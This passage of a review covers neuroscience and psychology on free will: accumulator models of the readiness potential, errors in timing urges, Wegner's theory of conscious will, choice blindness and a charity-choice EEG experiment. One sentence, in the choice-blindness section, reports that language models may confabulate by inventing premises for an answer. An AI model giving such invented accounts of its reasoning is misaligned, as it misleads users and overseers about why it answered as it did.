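However, the researchers chose the figure of 150 milliseconds in advance rather than deriving it from the model. They chose it because at about that time the EEG begins to differ most steeply between the two sides of the head, and earlier work had found that the pathway from the motor cortex to the spinal cord suddenly becomes more excitable. The simulated curve fitted about equally well when they ended it at 100 or 200 milliseconds. The agreement with W is suggestive, but it depends on when they assumed the crossing happened.

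They also describe the crossing as a commitment that can be revoked. They compare it to tipping the first in a row of dominoes, where someone might still remove a later one. That makes it more like a proximal intention than a commitment in the strict sense.

The drift explains why someone moves at all during a trial, since they agreed to move at some point. The noise explains the exact timing, and there may be no reason beyond a random fluctuation that they move at 7.3 seconds rather than 6.8. Schurger and colleagues give the example of a person reading the newspaper with a cup of coffee in reach, who put the cup there to drink from it but had no particular reason to reach for it at that instant. They suggest that fluctuations might also tip the balance between the coffee and a muffin. If so, the weak early signals of a left or right press that Soon and colleagues found could be chance leanings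 rather than signs of an unconscious decision.

### How much of the work does the noise do?

Bogler and colleagues think that many writers, including the model's own inventors, have overstated the part played by noise, though they don't defend Libet's reading of the RP. They simulated 10,000 trials with the 2012 parameters and separately added up what the drift and the noise had contributed by the time x reached the threshold. The drift had contributed 0.7 on average and the noise about zero. The drift's total exceeds the threshold of 0.298 because the leak drains much of it away. On many trials the noise's total was negative, so its net effect was to lower x. They compare the drift to a strong person leaning on a stuck door, and the noise to a weak person who rattles the door just before it springs open.

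Noise could still matter a great deal to the timing despite these totals, because pushes that go up as often as down should add up to about zero even if they alone determine when x crosses the threshold. Bogler and colleagues accept that in this model all the variation in waiting time between trials comes from the noise. The drift explains why a movement comes within a reasonable time, but its exact moment depends on the noise.

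Their stronger objection is to a common description of the model. According to Schurger and colleagues, the drift brings x close to the threshold, where it stays until random fluctuations push it across. But x climbs slowly from zero, and after five seconds it has covered only about nine tenths of the distance to its usual level. In the simulations, x had already crossed the threshold by then in 52.7 per cent of trials. In those trials, x crosses during a climb driven largely by the drift, before it can level off below the threshold. That climb could be seen as the gradual build-up of an intention to move, which would bring the model closer to the classical view.

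Bogler and colleagues also show that a model without any noise during the trial can explain much the same results. In this "linear ballistic accumulator", chance sets the starting level and the speed of the climb at the start of each trial, and x then rises in a straight line until it hits the threshold. The model produces realistic waiting times and fits the RP well. It also predicts quick responses to clicks that come when the signal is already high, so the click test can't rule it out. But its implications are the opposite of the 2012 model's, because the time of the movement is settled seconds in advance.

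Their general complaint is that nobody has measured the fluctuations the 2012 model relies on. Researchers infer them from averages, and the scalp EEG on a single trial mixes so many sources that it may never reveal them.

### Correlated noise

The 2012 model uses white noise, in which each random push is independent of the one before. Noise in the brain drifts, so a high value tends to follow a high value, and slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, fed the accumulator this kind of noise and reanalysed the data from the same 14 people. The strength of a fluctuation at frequency f was proportional to 1/f^b, where b is zero for white noise and grows as slow fluctuations become more dominant. The model fit best at b = 1.4, close to the 1.34 he measured in the participants'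 EEG.

With this change, he could ask whether the RP reflects the accumulator's total, as the 2012 paper had assumed, or the noise going into it. The two possibilities lead to opposite predictions about short and long waits. Suppose the threshold is 6 and the input is a steady 2 units per second on a short trial and 1 on a long trial. One second before the crossing, the total is 4 on the short trial and 5 on the long one. The early part of the RP should therefore be larger before long waits if it reflects the total, but larger before short waits if it reflects the input. Schurger found it was larger before short waits.

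He also added a second, slightly lower threshold for the moment when the brain can tell that a movement is coming. After a long wait, x tends to rise more gently and takes longer to get from the lower threshold to the upper one, so W should be earlier. This was true of 13 of the 14 participants, but the effect was tiny. The pooled correlation was −0.116, so waiting time accounted for little more than 1 per cent of the variation in W.

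These new predictions succeeded, but the version of the model that made them has drawbacks. If the RP reflects the input, then the 2012 paper's close fit between the RP and the accumulator's total was partly a coincidence. The new parameters (I = 0.1, k = 0.6, β = 0.1256) also put the usual level at 0.1/0.6 = 0.167, above the threshold. Bogler and colleagues point out that the drift alone would now carry x across. Without noise, x would cross after about 2.3 seconds on every trial, so the noise in this version varies the timing of movements that would happen anyway.

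### Signs of real preparation

If voluntary movements follow a consistent process of preparation, the EEG should vary less from trial to trial as the movement approaches. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, looked for this in a task that gave people a reason to act. Participants waited up to a minute for moving dots on a screen to all go in the same direction, and earned two pence for reporting that direction correctly. In some blocks, they could press two keys at once at any time to skip the wait and collect one penny. In other blocks, they could skip only when a cross on the screen turned red, and the computer matched the timing of these signals to each participant's own earlier skips.

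The recordings of 22 people became more alike before both kinds of skip. Part of this convergence was an artefact, because the researchers set the voltage at the key press to zero on every trial. But they did this in both conditions, and the EEG converged more before the freely chosen skips, starting almost 1.5 seconds ahead. The red signal came on average only 0.7 seconds before the press, so people's reaction to it can't account for the whole difference. The two conditions did not differ in this way before the dots began to move together, which suggests that the convergence is related to the action rather than the general situation.

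An accumulator also produces some convergence by itself, because every path must reach the threshold. To match the data, however, Khalighinejad and colleagues had to let the strength of the noise, c, change during the trial. In the best fits, it fell before free skips and rose before instructed ones. The fitted drift and leak were also lower before free skips, but in the model that makes paths more scattered, so the falling noise had to account for the convergence. If noise in the brain does fall before a voluntary action, the process involves more than waiting for a chance crossing. The analysis covered only periods that ended in an action, though, so it can't show how often the noise falls in the same way without an action following.

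Animal studies have found even earlier signals. In one task, rats waited for a large reward but sometimes gave up and took a small one. Researchers found some neurons whose firing was related to how long the rat would wait and others whose firing ramped up just before it moved. Schurger interprets the first group as inputs to an accumulator and the second as its output. Bogler and colleagues reply that most of the predictive firing was brief and came around the start of the trial or even before it. That fits a waiting time set in advance better than one that emerges from continuing noise.

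In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained six thirsty mice to pull a lever for water without a cue. A fluorescent marker showed the activity of nerve cells across the upper surface of the cortex. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish activity before a pull from activity at random times, then measured how long before the pull the classifiers still did better than chance. With data pooled from several sessions, the averages for the six mice ranged from about 5 to 7.5 seconds.

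Some of that lead came from earlier pulls. Mice often pulled the lever at regular intervals, so activity related to one pull could help predict the next. When Mitelut and colleagues kept only pulls made at least 15 seconds after the previous one, the average lead times shrank to between 1.6 and 3.1 seconds. They rose to between 3 and 7 seconds when the researchers filtered out the faster changes in the signal. The simple accumulator does not easily explain a lead at the upper end of that range, because with the leak that fits human waiting times, a fluctuation loses about 92 per cent of its size in five seconds.

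It is less clear what the early signal in the mice represents. The lever gave no water if the mouse had pulled it in the previous three seconds, so the mice had a reason to hold back, and activity in the motor cortex fell from about five seconds before a pull. The mice may have been timing a wait. Movements of the left paw unrelated to the lever are a better comparison with Libet's task. Activity in the motor cortex rose for one to two seconds before these movements, much like a human RP, but the classifiers could not predict them better than chance. The mouse results are therefore evidence of early preparation for a rewarded action, but not for an idle movement.

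### Interrupting people to ask

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz tried to distinguish between the rival models in *Probing for Intentions* (2025). Twenty-four students pressed the space bar whenever they felt like it after about three seconds. On some trials a tone sounded before they pressed, and they had to hold back the movement and say whether they had been preparing to move when they heard it. If the RP begins with an unconscious decision, or with the start of preparation, it should be larger before the tone on trials where people said they had been preparing to move.

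In the 20 people with a visible readiness potential (RP), the EEG looked the same before a "yes" as before a "no". The data were about eleven times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. An RP did appear before tones that came too late for people to stop themselves. When the researchers counted those trials as "yes" answers, a difference emerged, which may explain why some earlier experiments linked the RP with awareness of preparing to move.

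They then simulated the experiment. The ballistic model and a model of the classical view, in which a hidden decision starts a steady climb, both predicted a difference that the EEG did not show. The noisy accumulator of 2012 reproduced the result, but only when they assumed that people base their answer on whether x rises or falls in the fifth of a second *after* the tone. The direction of the next few random steps hardly depends on the path so far, so the EEG before the tone looks the same whatever the answer. The version with correlated noise failed, and the experiment did not show the difference between short and long waits that had supported that version in 2018.

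This result favours the 2012 model only if people judge their own preparation from the process behind the RP. If they use some other signal, all the models fit. One candidate is a fast rhythm over the motor cortex, between 12 and 20 cycles per second, which was weaker before tones to which people answered yes. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz think the answers more likely depend on a signal like this than on the RP alone. If they are right, their experiment separates the RP from people's sense of preparing but does not show what produces the RP.

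*Probing for Intentions* mentions two further lines of work. In 2024 the same group and a colleague reported that simulated networks of spiking neurons, driven by spontaneous fluctuations, can produce the slow ramps seen before movement both in single cells and in whole networks. This makes the accumulator more biologically plausible, though a simulation can show only that a brain could work this way. Separately, Schmidt and colleagues proposed that the RP is part of very slow waves, with cycles of more than ten seconds, that are always present in the EEG. People would then be more likely to move during the negative part of a wave, and nothing would need to accumulate from the start of a trial. The mice's lever pulls did cluster at particular points of slow waves, but this is weak support because regular pulling can itself create such waves.

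### Where the dispute stands

The argument against Libet's reading holds even if the accumulator model is wrong, because it requires only that some process without an early decision can produce the same ramp. The ramp then no longer counts as evidence of an early decision. The objections to the 2012 model don't restore that inference, but they do bear on whether something else fixes the time of a movement early on. Bogler and colleagues regard that question as open, and the 2025 experiment has not settled it. Following the build-up on single trials with electrodes inside the brain, including when it fades and no movement comes, would be a more direct test than another average of scalp recordings.

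Even if the accumulator model were clearly confirmed, we would not know whether the brain's fluctuations are truly random. The model's noise comes from a random number generator, which the brain doesn't have. Bogler and colleagues note that the fluctuations may only look random to researchers who don't know their causes. In that case, earlier events in the brain would still determine exactly when a person moves, although none of those events would be a decision to move.

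## Can people tell when and why they acted?

Libet's conclusion depends on the W time as much as on the readiness potential (RP). If people misjudge when they first felt the urge to move, part of the gap between brain activity and urge comes from errors in their reports. Psychologists have also found ways to make people give mistaken accounts of which actions were their own and why they did them.

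### What a W report requires

To report W, a participant has to notice an urge while watching a moving spot, match the urge to one position of the spot, and remember that position until the trial ends. There is little room for error, because Libet's average W of 204 milliseconds before the movement corresponds to less than five of the 60 divisions on his clock.

Astronomers met a similar problem two centuries earlier, when they timed stars crossing a line in the telescope's field of view. In 1796 David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, lost his job because his timings differed from those of the Astronomer Royal. The Prussian astronomer Friedrich Bessel later argued that each observer has their own constant bias, whatever their training. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026) tell this story in *Decoding time from space*, a review of experiments with rotating clocks, which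 have much the same weakness.

An urge is hard to time precisely if it has no sharp beginning. Libet's instructions don't specify which part of it to report, and *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* suggests that people probably report when they reached a final decision, not when they began to consider moving. Even a key press takes more than 200 milliseconds, and people give an earlier time for it if asked about its start instead of its end.

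Matching the urge to the spot adds another error, because some experiences take longer than others to reach awareness. In one experiment, a flash had to come 60 to 80 milliseconds before a sound for people to perceive the two as simultaneous. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for a spot and an urge. People may also misremember where the spot was, since they tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was.

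Han and colleagues write the reported time as

t′ = t + ε₁ + ε₂,

where t is the time of the event, ε₁ is the delay before the person becomes aware of it, and ε₂ is the combined effect of all the biases in the report, which can be positive or negative. Experimenters can measure the total error, ε₁ + ε₂, for a tone or a skin pulse but not for an urge, which is why Libet had to borrow his correction from the skin pulses.

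The total error isn't even stable for sounds. Across the studies in the review, the average report of when a sound began ranged from 166 milliseconds too early to 95 milliseconds too late. In one of these studies, each person's reports also varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 111 milliseconds. Averaging removes most of this scatter. With 40 reports, as in each of Libet's series, the uncertainty in the average falls to 111/√40, or about 18 milliseconds. But averaging doesn't reduce a bias that affects every report in the same way.

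In the same study, people placed 10 to 15 per cent of their decisions to press a key after the key press. Random scatter in the reports could explain much of this. If reports of an urge vary as widely as reports of a sound, and the true W is 150 milliseconds before the press, scatter alone would put about 9 per cent of the reports after it. Single reports of W are therefore very unreliable, even if the average is roughly right.

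The clock's design also affects W, which moves closer to the key press when the hand turns faster or the clock face has fewer markings. The size of the clock and the length of the hand make no difference. The urge itself presumably doesn't depend on the markings, so at least some of the variation in W must come from how people read the clock.

Asking for W may also change the brain activity that researchers want to compare with it. In *On Measuring the Perceived Onsets of Spontaneous Actions*, Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2006) note their earlier finding that activity in the pre-SMA, next to the supplementary motor area, increases when people time their intentions. For *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*, Kong, Barlerin and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 25 people. When no tone followed the key press, the early part of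 the RP was larger if people timed their decision than if they timed the press.

### Events after the movement can shift W

If W simply recorded a past moment, nothing that happened after the movement should change it. In 2007 Hakwan Lau's team tested this with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which uses a magnetic pulse from a coil on the scalp to briefly disturb the brain tissue underneath. In *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*, people made a simple spontaneous movement and received a pulse to the pre-SMA either immediately or 200 milliseconds afterwards. At either timing, the pulse made people report their intention as earlier and their movement as later. Control experiments showed that the effect depended on where and when the pulse was delivered.

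If the pulse had only shifted people's memory of the spot forwards or backwards, both reports should have moved in the same direction. The result suggests that the brain is still working out when an intention began at least 200 milliseconds after the person has acted on it.

In *We infer rather than perceive the moment we decided to act* (2009), William Banks and Eve Isham had participants press a button whenever they liked. A beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after each press misled them about when they had pressed. The later the beep, the later they reported deciding. At every delay except the shortest, the reported time of the decision fell after their muscles had begun to act. These reports must be wrong if the decisions caused the presses.

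In a second experiment, participants watched their own hand on video, with or without a delay of 120 milliseconds. The delay made them report their decision as happening 44 milliseconds later. Banks and Isham concluded that people largely infer the time of a decision from the apparent time of the response, and that any brain event before the response has "at most, a small influence". The video result alone doesn't support such a strong claim. If people had relied entirely on what they saw, the reported time should have moved by about 120 milliseconds, but it moved by little more than a third of that. They may also have relied on sensations in the hand, which a video can't delay, or on some direct awareness of deciding.

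Later work has confirmed that feedback affects such reports. In *Temporal experience modifies future thoughts*, people who heard a delayed tone reported deciding later and also rated their decisions as more difficult. Changing how difficult the decisions seemed did not change W. In a 57-person experiment in *A HTML5 open source tool to conduct studies based on Libet's clock*, delaying feedback by half a second made people report the key press itself about 37 milliseconds later. So people misjudge the time of movements they can see and feel, as well as the time of their intentions.

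Kong and colleagues put participants in virtual reality and, in some blocks, played a tone 250 milliseconds after the key press. When the tone played, participants reported times for both the decision and the press that were closer to it. Psychologists call this temporal binding, and one explanation is that people combine several uncertain cues to estimate when something happened. A tone has a clear beginning, so it influences estimates of nearby events whose timing is less clear. Han and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the tone changes where on the clock face people are attending and they then report a position close to that. In that case, the tone may change how people read the clock without changing their experience of deciding.

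Some changes to the experiment do not detectably shift W, the reported time of the decision. In Kong's experiment, showing the clock 45 centimetres away instead of three metres made people report the key press as earlier, but had no detectable effect on W. *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* (Shum, Galang and Brass, 2025) tested whether sensations from the hand contribute to the decision to move. The 78 participants held a hand and forearm in water at 10 °C for 20 seconds before doing Libet's task. Average W was 76 milliseconds before the press after chilling the hand that pressed the key, 67 after chilling the other hand, and 77 after warm water. The data were about 17 times as probable if the water made no difference as if it did.

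This null result doesn't conflict with the experiments on delayed feedback, because the cold came before the movement and gave no misleading information about when the movement happened. It also doesn't prove that sensations from the hand are irrelevant, because the chilling was mild, and pain may have sped people up while numbness slowed them down. In all three conditions, W was less than half as long before the movement as in the 1983 experiment, which is more striking for Libet's purposes.

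The beeps and videos shifted reported times by tens of milliseconds. In Libet's series without preplanning, the RP usually led W by about 350 milliseconds, so errors of this size would not reverse the order. They could account for much of the lead in the five series where it was only about 90 milliseconds.

### Asking before the movement

Asking in a different way produces a much larger change. In *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016) interrupted people during the task instead of having them look back. Twelve people looked at pictures of landscapes and pressed a button with either thumb whenever they wanted the next one. A beep sounded at a random moment. If they already intended to press, they had to hold back; otherwise, they were to ignore the beep. The researchers used the times at which beeps did and didn't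 stop people to estimate when the intention began. The same people also did a version of Libet's task.

The intention began on average 0.15 seconds before the press when measured with the clock, and 2.17 seconds before it when measured with the beeps. All twelve people showed a difference in this direction. The change of method also reversed Libet's order of events. In the task with beeps, the RP began about 1.5 seconds before the press on average, and in ten of the twelve people the estimated intention came before the RP.

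This doesn't show that a conscious intention started the RP. Hearing a beep may prompt people to think about pressing. They also knew all along that they would press soon, so a "yes" may express that general plan and not an urge to move now. The two-threshold model described earlier, in which people detect preparation sooner if someone asks, would also explain the result. On any of these accounts, the clock and the beeps measure different stages of a gradual process, and W may not correspond to any single moment.

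An experiment in *Action fluency and conscious intention* studied more definite intentions. People typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals. When a tone interrupted them between words, they reported whether they had been about to type the next word and, if so, which word it was. Again, the intention began more than a second before the estimated start of typing. An EEG signal resembling the RP was stronger before tones that interrupted an intention than before other tones, whereas the 2025 experiment with the space bar found no such difference. Perhaps intending to type a particular word involves more than preparing an arbitrary key press, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

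### Wegner's theory of the feeling of will

The American psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people infer both when they decided and that they acted at all. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley asked readers to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You get the idea that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. When the same thing happens again a little later, you would probably begin to feel that you were moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that people are in the same position with their own arms and legs. They have thoughts about what their limbs will do, the limbs do it, and they conclude that their thoughts caused the movement.

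The inference depends on three conditions. The thought has to come shortly before the action (priority), it has to fit the action (consistency), and there must be no obvious rival cause (exclusivity). If the branch moved before you thought of it, if a different branch moved, or if you noticed someone shaking the tree, the feeling would disappear. Wegner and Wheatley estimate that the thought can come at most three to 30 seconds before the action, depending on whether people perceive the connection directly or work it out from memory.

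According to the theory, unconscious processes produce the thought and other unconscious processes produce the action. These processes may or may not influence each other. The feeling of will arises when the thought appears to have caused the action, whether or not it did. A falling barometer reliably comes before a storm without causing it, because a drop in air pressure leads to both. A conscious thought might be related to an action in the same way.

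Wegner and Wheatley cite Libet's results as perhaps the most compelling evidence that the feeling of will might not reflect a real causal link. That evidence is weaker now, because the RP may not show an early decision at all. But they also describe many cases in which people act without the feeling of will, or have the feeling without performing the action.

People sometimes act without feeling that they do. Patients with alien hand syndrome, which can follow brain damage, find that one hand acts on its own. One woman's left hand would grab nearby objects, pick at her clothes and grasp her throat while she slept, so she tied the arm down at night. Ouija board users push the pointer without feeling that they are pushing it. Under hypnosis, people raise an arm and report that it rose by itself. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* (Lush and Dienes, 2019)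 describes a theory that hypnotic responses are ordinary intentional actions that people experience as involuntary because they are unaware of their intention.

Wegner and a colleague led students to give another person part of the credit for their own answers. Each student placed their fingers under the other person's, on keys for "yes" and "no", and tried to sense that person's unconscious muscle movements in response to simple questions, such as whether Washington, DC is the capital of the United States. The other person was an accomplice of the experimenters and heard no questions, so the answers came from the students. The students gave the right answer 87 per cent of the time but attributed 37 per cent of the influence to the accomplice.

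### I Spy

Wegner and Wheatley designed an experiment based on the Ouija board to show that people can also feel they willed something they didn't do. The participants were 23 male and 28 female students. Each sat facing an accomplice who posed as another student, and both put their fingertips on a small square board mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small objects, including a swan, a car and a dinosaur, from the children's book *I Spy*.

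About every 30 seconds, the student heard music through the headphones as a cue to stop the cursor. After each stop, the student marked a point on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted its position to a score from 0 to 100. The student also heard occasional words, such as "swan", supposedly as a distraction, and believed that the accomplice was hearing different ones.

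In fact the accomplice heard instructions, which on four trials were to move the cursor to a particular object and stop there at a set time. The student heard the name of that object 30 seconds before the stop, five seconds before, one second before, or one second after. Because the accomplice caused all four stops, any effect of the timing on the student's score had to come from the thought the word prompted.

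The students gave an average score of about 60 when the word came one or five seconds before the stop, and about 45 when it came too early or too late. A thought at the right time therefore increased the feeling of having intended the stop, as the priority condition predicts.

However, Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, points out that the change is small. The students did not say that they alone had made the stop, although Wegner claimed that the experiment created an experience of will. A score near the middle of the scale is reasonable for someone whose fingers are on a board that two people are moving. The students were helping to move the board, and the word changed how much they thought they had contributed.

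Other experiments have found similar effects. In one, participants looked in a mirror at an accomplice's arms, positioned to look like their own. They felt more in control of the arms' movements if they heard a matching instruction, such as "make the OK sign", just before each one. Their ratings rose by about one point on a seven-point scale, but the average stayed below three. In another experiment, participants tried to stop a moving square on a screen that the computer could also stop. They took more credit for the stop if the researchers had primed them with the place where the square stopped. Prior thoughts affect people's sense that they caused an action in several settings, but mostly where it is unclear who caused it.

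Nahmias also doubts that Wegner's conditions fully explain the ordinary feeling of acting. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a woman called Christina who lost her sense of her body's position and movement and learned to move again by watching her limbs. Her intentions came before her movements, matched them and were their only apparent cause, yet she described herself as "disembodied". A practised musician can feel fully in charge of a performance without a separate thought before each note. The conditions are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for this feeling, although Nahmias accepts that they contribute to it.

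Electrical stimulation of the brain also suggests that feelings about action have a more direct source than inference. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reports that a weak current in the supplementary motor area can give patients an urge to move a particular body part, and that a stronger current at the same point makes the corresponding muscles contract. The urge therefore seems closely tied to the brain's preparation for the movement, which is hard to explain if people only infer the urge afterwards. But Wegner's theory is mainly about authorship, the feeling of having moved on purpose, which is different from an urge to move. The stimulation results therefore bear more on W than on his theory.

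### Reasons that people didn't have

Knowing that one acted is different from knowing why. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements. They proposed that people commonly explain their behaviour using general theories about what makes someone act. An outside observer with the same theories would give much the same explanation.

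In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether it could have influenced them, almost everyone denied it.

The shoppers were clearly wrong about the influence of position, but they may have been right about their reasons. Someone who inspects the stockings from left to right may like the last pair best and choose it for that reason. Position would then explain why that pair seemed best, but the shopper could still be right to say, "I chose it because it seemed the best."

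In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more direct way to detect false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed the swap at once on only about 13 per cent of these trials. The figure rises to about a quarter if we include people who later said they had suspected something.

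On the remaining trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. These explanations must be false, because the face they had chosen lacked those features. Giving a false account of one's reasons without intending to deceive is called confabulation. Researchers have since reported something similar in language models, which may invent premises to support an answer.

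The effect, known as choice blindness, shows how easily people can produce a convincing explanation, but not that their original choices had no reasons behind them. The faces were of strangers, the choice had no consequences, and participants were looking at the wrong photograph when they explained it. Some may have described what was attractive about the face in front of them. In everyday life, people are looking at what they actually chose, so an explanation based on what they see may often be right.

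Patients with a severed connection between the two halves of the brain provide a more extreme example. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a picture of a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controlled speech, and a snowy scene to the right hemisphere. Choosing from another set of pictures, the patient pointed to a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The patient explained that the shovel was needed to clean out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere had not seen the snowy scene that had presumably guided the left hand, but the patient gave this reason without hesitation.

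### Is the will an illusion?

In his 2002 book *The Illusion of Conscious Will*, Wegner concluded from such errors that when we feel like conscious agents, we are "technically wrong all the time". But showing that a feeling is sometimes wrong doesn't show that it is always wrong. Two lines of equal length can look unequal when arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, but this doesn't mean that people always misjudge length.

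Nahmias argues that an experience is an illusion only if it represents something as having a feature it lacks. So Wegner has to show both what the feeling of will represents and that this is false. If the feeling represents a soul that moves the body from outside the chain of physical causes, it is probably an illusion, but the experiments add little to the case against such a soul. If it includes a conviction that people can't be mistaken about their own motives, the confabulation experiments would refute that conviction. But Nahmias doubts that people have it, since they readily admit that they sometimes don't know why they did something.

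The feeling might instead represent only that one's intention caused the action. To prove that this is an illusion, Wegner would have to show that intentions don't cause actions. The I Spy experiment can't show this, because it examined stops that someone else caused. It shows what happens to the feeling when the student's thought isn't the cause, but it doesn't measure how often thoughts are the cause when people act alone.

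Wegner also argued that behaviour is really caused by a hugely complicated set of mechanisms that nobody can perceive. That is true, but the intention may be part of those mechanisms. A driver who turns the steering wheel causes the car to turn, even without knowing anything about the parts that connect the wheel to the tyres.

The philosopher Tim Bayne has similarly objected that how an experience arises does not settle whether it is accurate. Vision, for example, depends heavily on unconscious inference and is mostly reliable. If intentions usually cause the actions that follow and match them, a mechanism based on priority, consistency and exclusivity will usually be right. It will fail mainly in situations that someone has designed to mislead it.

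Wegner replied that "will" has two meanings. One is the feeling of doing something, and the other is the causal relation between a person's conscious thoughts and actions, which scientists have to establish by studying how the thoughts and actions vary together. He accepted that this causal relation might exist and denied only that people perceive it directly through the feeling. He wrote cautiously in *The mind's best trick* that experiences of conscious will "might not reflect direct perceptions of conscious thought causing action". In a later passage that Nahmias quotes, he says that his work has left the question of whether thought causes action "in peace".

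The experiments support this narrower claim well. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the statement that people are wrong *all* the time, because if their thoughts sometimes cause their actions, the feeling is sometimes right.

Alfred Mele, another philosopher, points out that Wegner's argument also assumes that all actions come about in basically the same way. If they did, and conscious intentions played no part in moving a Ouija pointer, they would play no part in any other action. Mele sees no reason to accept the assumption. In *Effective Intentions* (2009), he also presents evidence that intentions do make a difference. In one study of women who intended to examine their breasts for lumps in the coming month, all those who wrote down when and where they would do it carried out the examination, compared with 53 per cent of the others.

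The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who pioneered research on such plans, proposed that they work by linking an action to a later cue. When the cue comes, the person may act without another conscious thought. Wegner and Wheatley cite this idea to explain why an action planned long ago might not feel willed. If Gollwitzer is right, a distal intention can bring about an action even when the feeling of will is missing. But the study of breast examinations can't show that the plan had to be conscious to have this effect, because it had no group of women who had formed the same plan unconsciously.

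## Do the brain findings hold for choices made for reasons?

Libet's volunteers had a reason to take part in his experiment, but no reason to flex a wrist at one moment rather than another. In most sessions he also told them not to plan the movement, so deliberating about when to move would have gone against his instructions. In *Free Wally* (2019), Verbaarschot, Farquhar and Haselager doubt that a conscious intention would precede such a movement in daily life. They also note that people asked why they made one can only shrug or say they just wanted to.

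Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, explain that researchers favoured arbitrary movements partly because they thought a completely free act should not depend on anything external. A reasoned choice depends on what the options are worth, which they counted as external. But it makes little sense to praise or blame anyone for an arbitrary choice, and debates about free will and responsibility are mostly about reasoned choices with consequences, such as whether to help a friend or study for a test. Maoz and colleagues call these choices deliberate.

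Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, doubt that having reasons for a choice would change the brain activity before the movement. Someone choosing between a train to Paris and a train to Edinburgh compares costs and benefits, probably using brain circuits that deal with reward. But the person then only has to click a box, a movement much like those in Libet's task. If the readiness potential (RP) reflects preparation for the movement, it should appear before both kinds of movement. If it appears because chance fluctuations set off arbitrary movements, as in the accumulator model, it should shrink or vanish when reasons settle the choice.

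### A thousand dollars for charity

Maoz and colleagues tested these predictions with 20 people active in social causes. The participants first rated 50 real charities from 1 to 7 by how much they would like to give each one $1,000. Then, on each of 360 trials, two causes appeared side by side on a screen, and participants pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided.

In deliberate blocks, participants chose which charity should get the $1,000. In arbitrary blocks, both charities could get $500 whichever key participants pressed, and the researchers urged them not to follow their preferences. A lottery decided which choices led to real donations. One charity chosen by each participant received $20, and one participant's charity received a further $1,000. If the lottery picked an arbitrary trial, the two charities shared the money.

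The screens and movements were the same in both kinds of block. To make sure participants also read the causes in arbitrary blocks, the researchers sometimes asked which of four causes had appeared on the previous trial. Participants made few mistakes, with about the same number in each condition. Half the pairs were easy, with ratings at least four points apart, and half were hard, with ratings one point apart.

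The researchers excluded one person for a poor EEG recording and one for very slow responses. The results for the other 18 suggest that they deliberated when the choice mattered and mostly chose without deliberating when it didn't.

| Type of choice | Average time to press | Chose the higher-rated charity |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, easy | 2.13 s | 99% |
| Deliberate, hard | 2.52 s | 83% |
| Arbitrary, easy | 0.98 s | 54% |
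| Arbitrary, hard | 1.00 s | 49% |

A clear RP preceded the arbitrary choices. Before the deliberate choices, the average voltage in the last half second did not differ significantly from zero. Over the last second, the voltage sloped about seven times as steeply before arbitrary choices as before deliberate ones. The lateralized readiness potential (LRP), which appears once preparation favours one hand, was about the same in both conditions. So people were preparing a hand movement in both conditions, but the usual slow build-up appeared only before arbitrary choices.

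### Absent or only smaller?

It is less certain that the RP was completely absent before deliberate choices. In the first analysis, the data did not clearly favour its presence or its absence. When the researchers then measured the voltage relative to its level between 1 and 0.5 seconds before the press, the data were about three times as probable without an RP as with one. But an RP may already have begun by then, in which case this method subtracts part of it. The slopes don't have this problem, and they also favour absence on average. Even so, five of the 18 people had a significant downward slope before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones.

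In reports published with the paper by Maoz and colleagues, *eLife*'s reviewers raised further doubts. In arbitrary blocks, people knew before the causes appeared that either key would do, so they could start preparing early. The causes also produced a negative wave in the EEG about 0.6 to 1.2 seconds after they appeared. Arbitrary presses came during this wave and deliberate presses came after it, so the wave may have added to the RP only in the arbitrary condition. Maoz and colleagues reply that the wave reached about 1 microvolt at most, compared with about 2.5 for the RP. It could account for some of the difference between conditions, but probably not all.

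Deliberate choices also took more than twice as long, which might have spread out a slow signal and made it harder to detect. To check this, the researchers compared each person's faster deliberate choices (1.63 seconds on average) with their slower arbitrary ones (1.40 seconds). The RP was still much larger before the arbitrary choices.

The experiment is good evidence that the RP was much smaller before deliberate choices, but weaker evidence that it was absent. The difference matters because, as one reviewer pointed out, Libet's argument would still apply to deliberate choices if a smaller RP began before people were aware of deciding.

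### Two sets of accumulators

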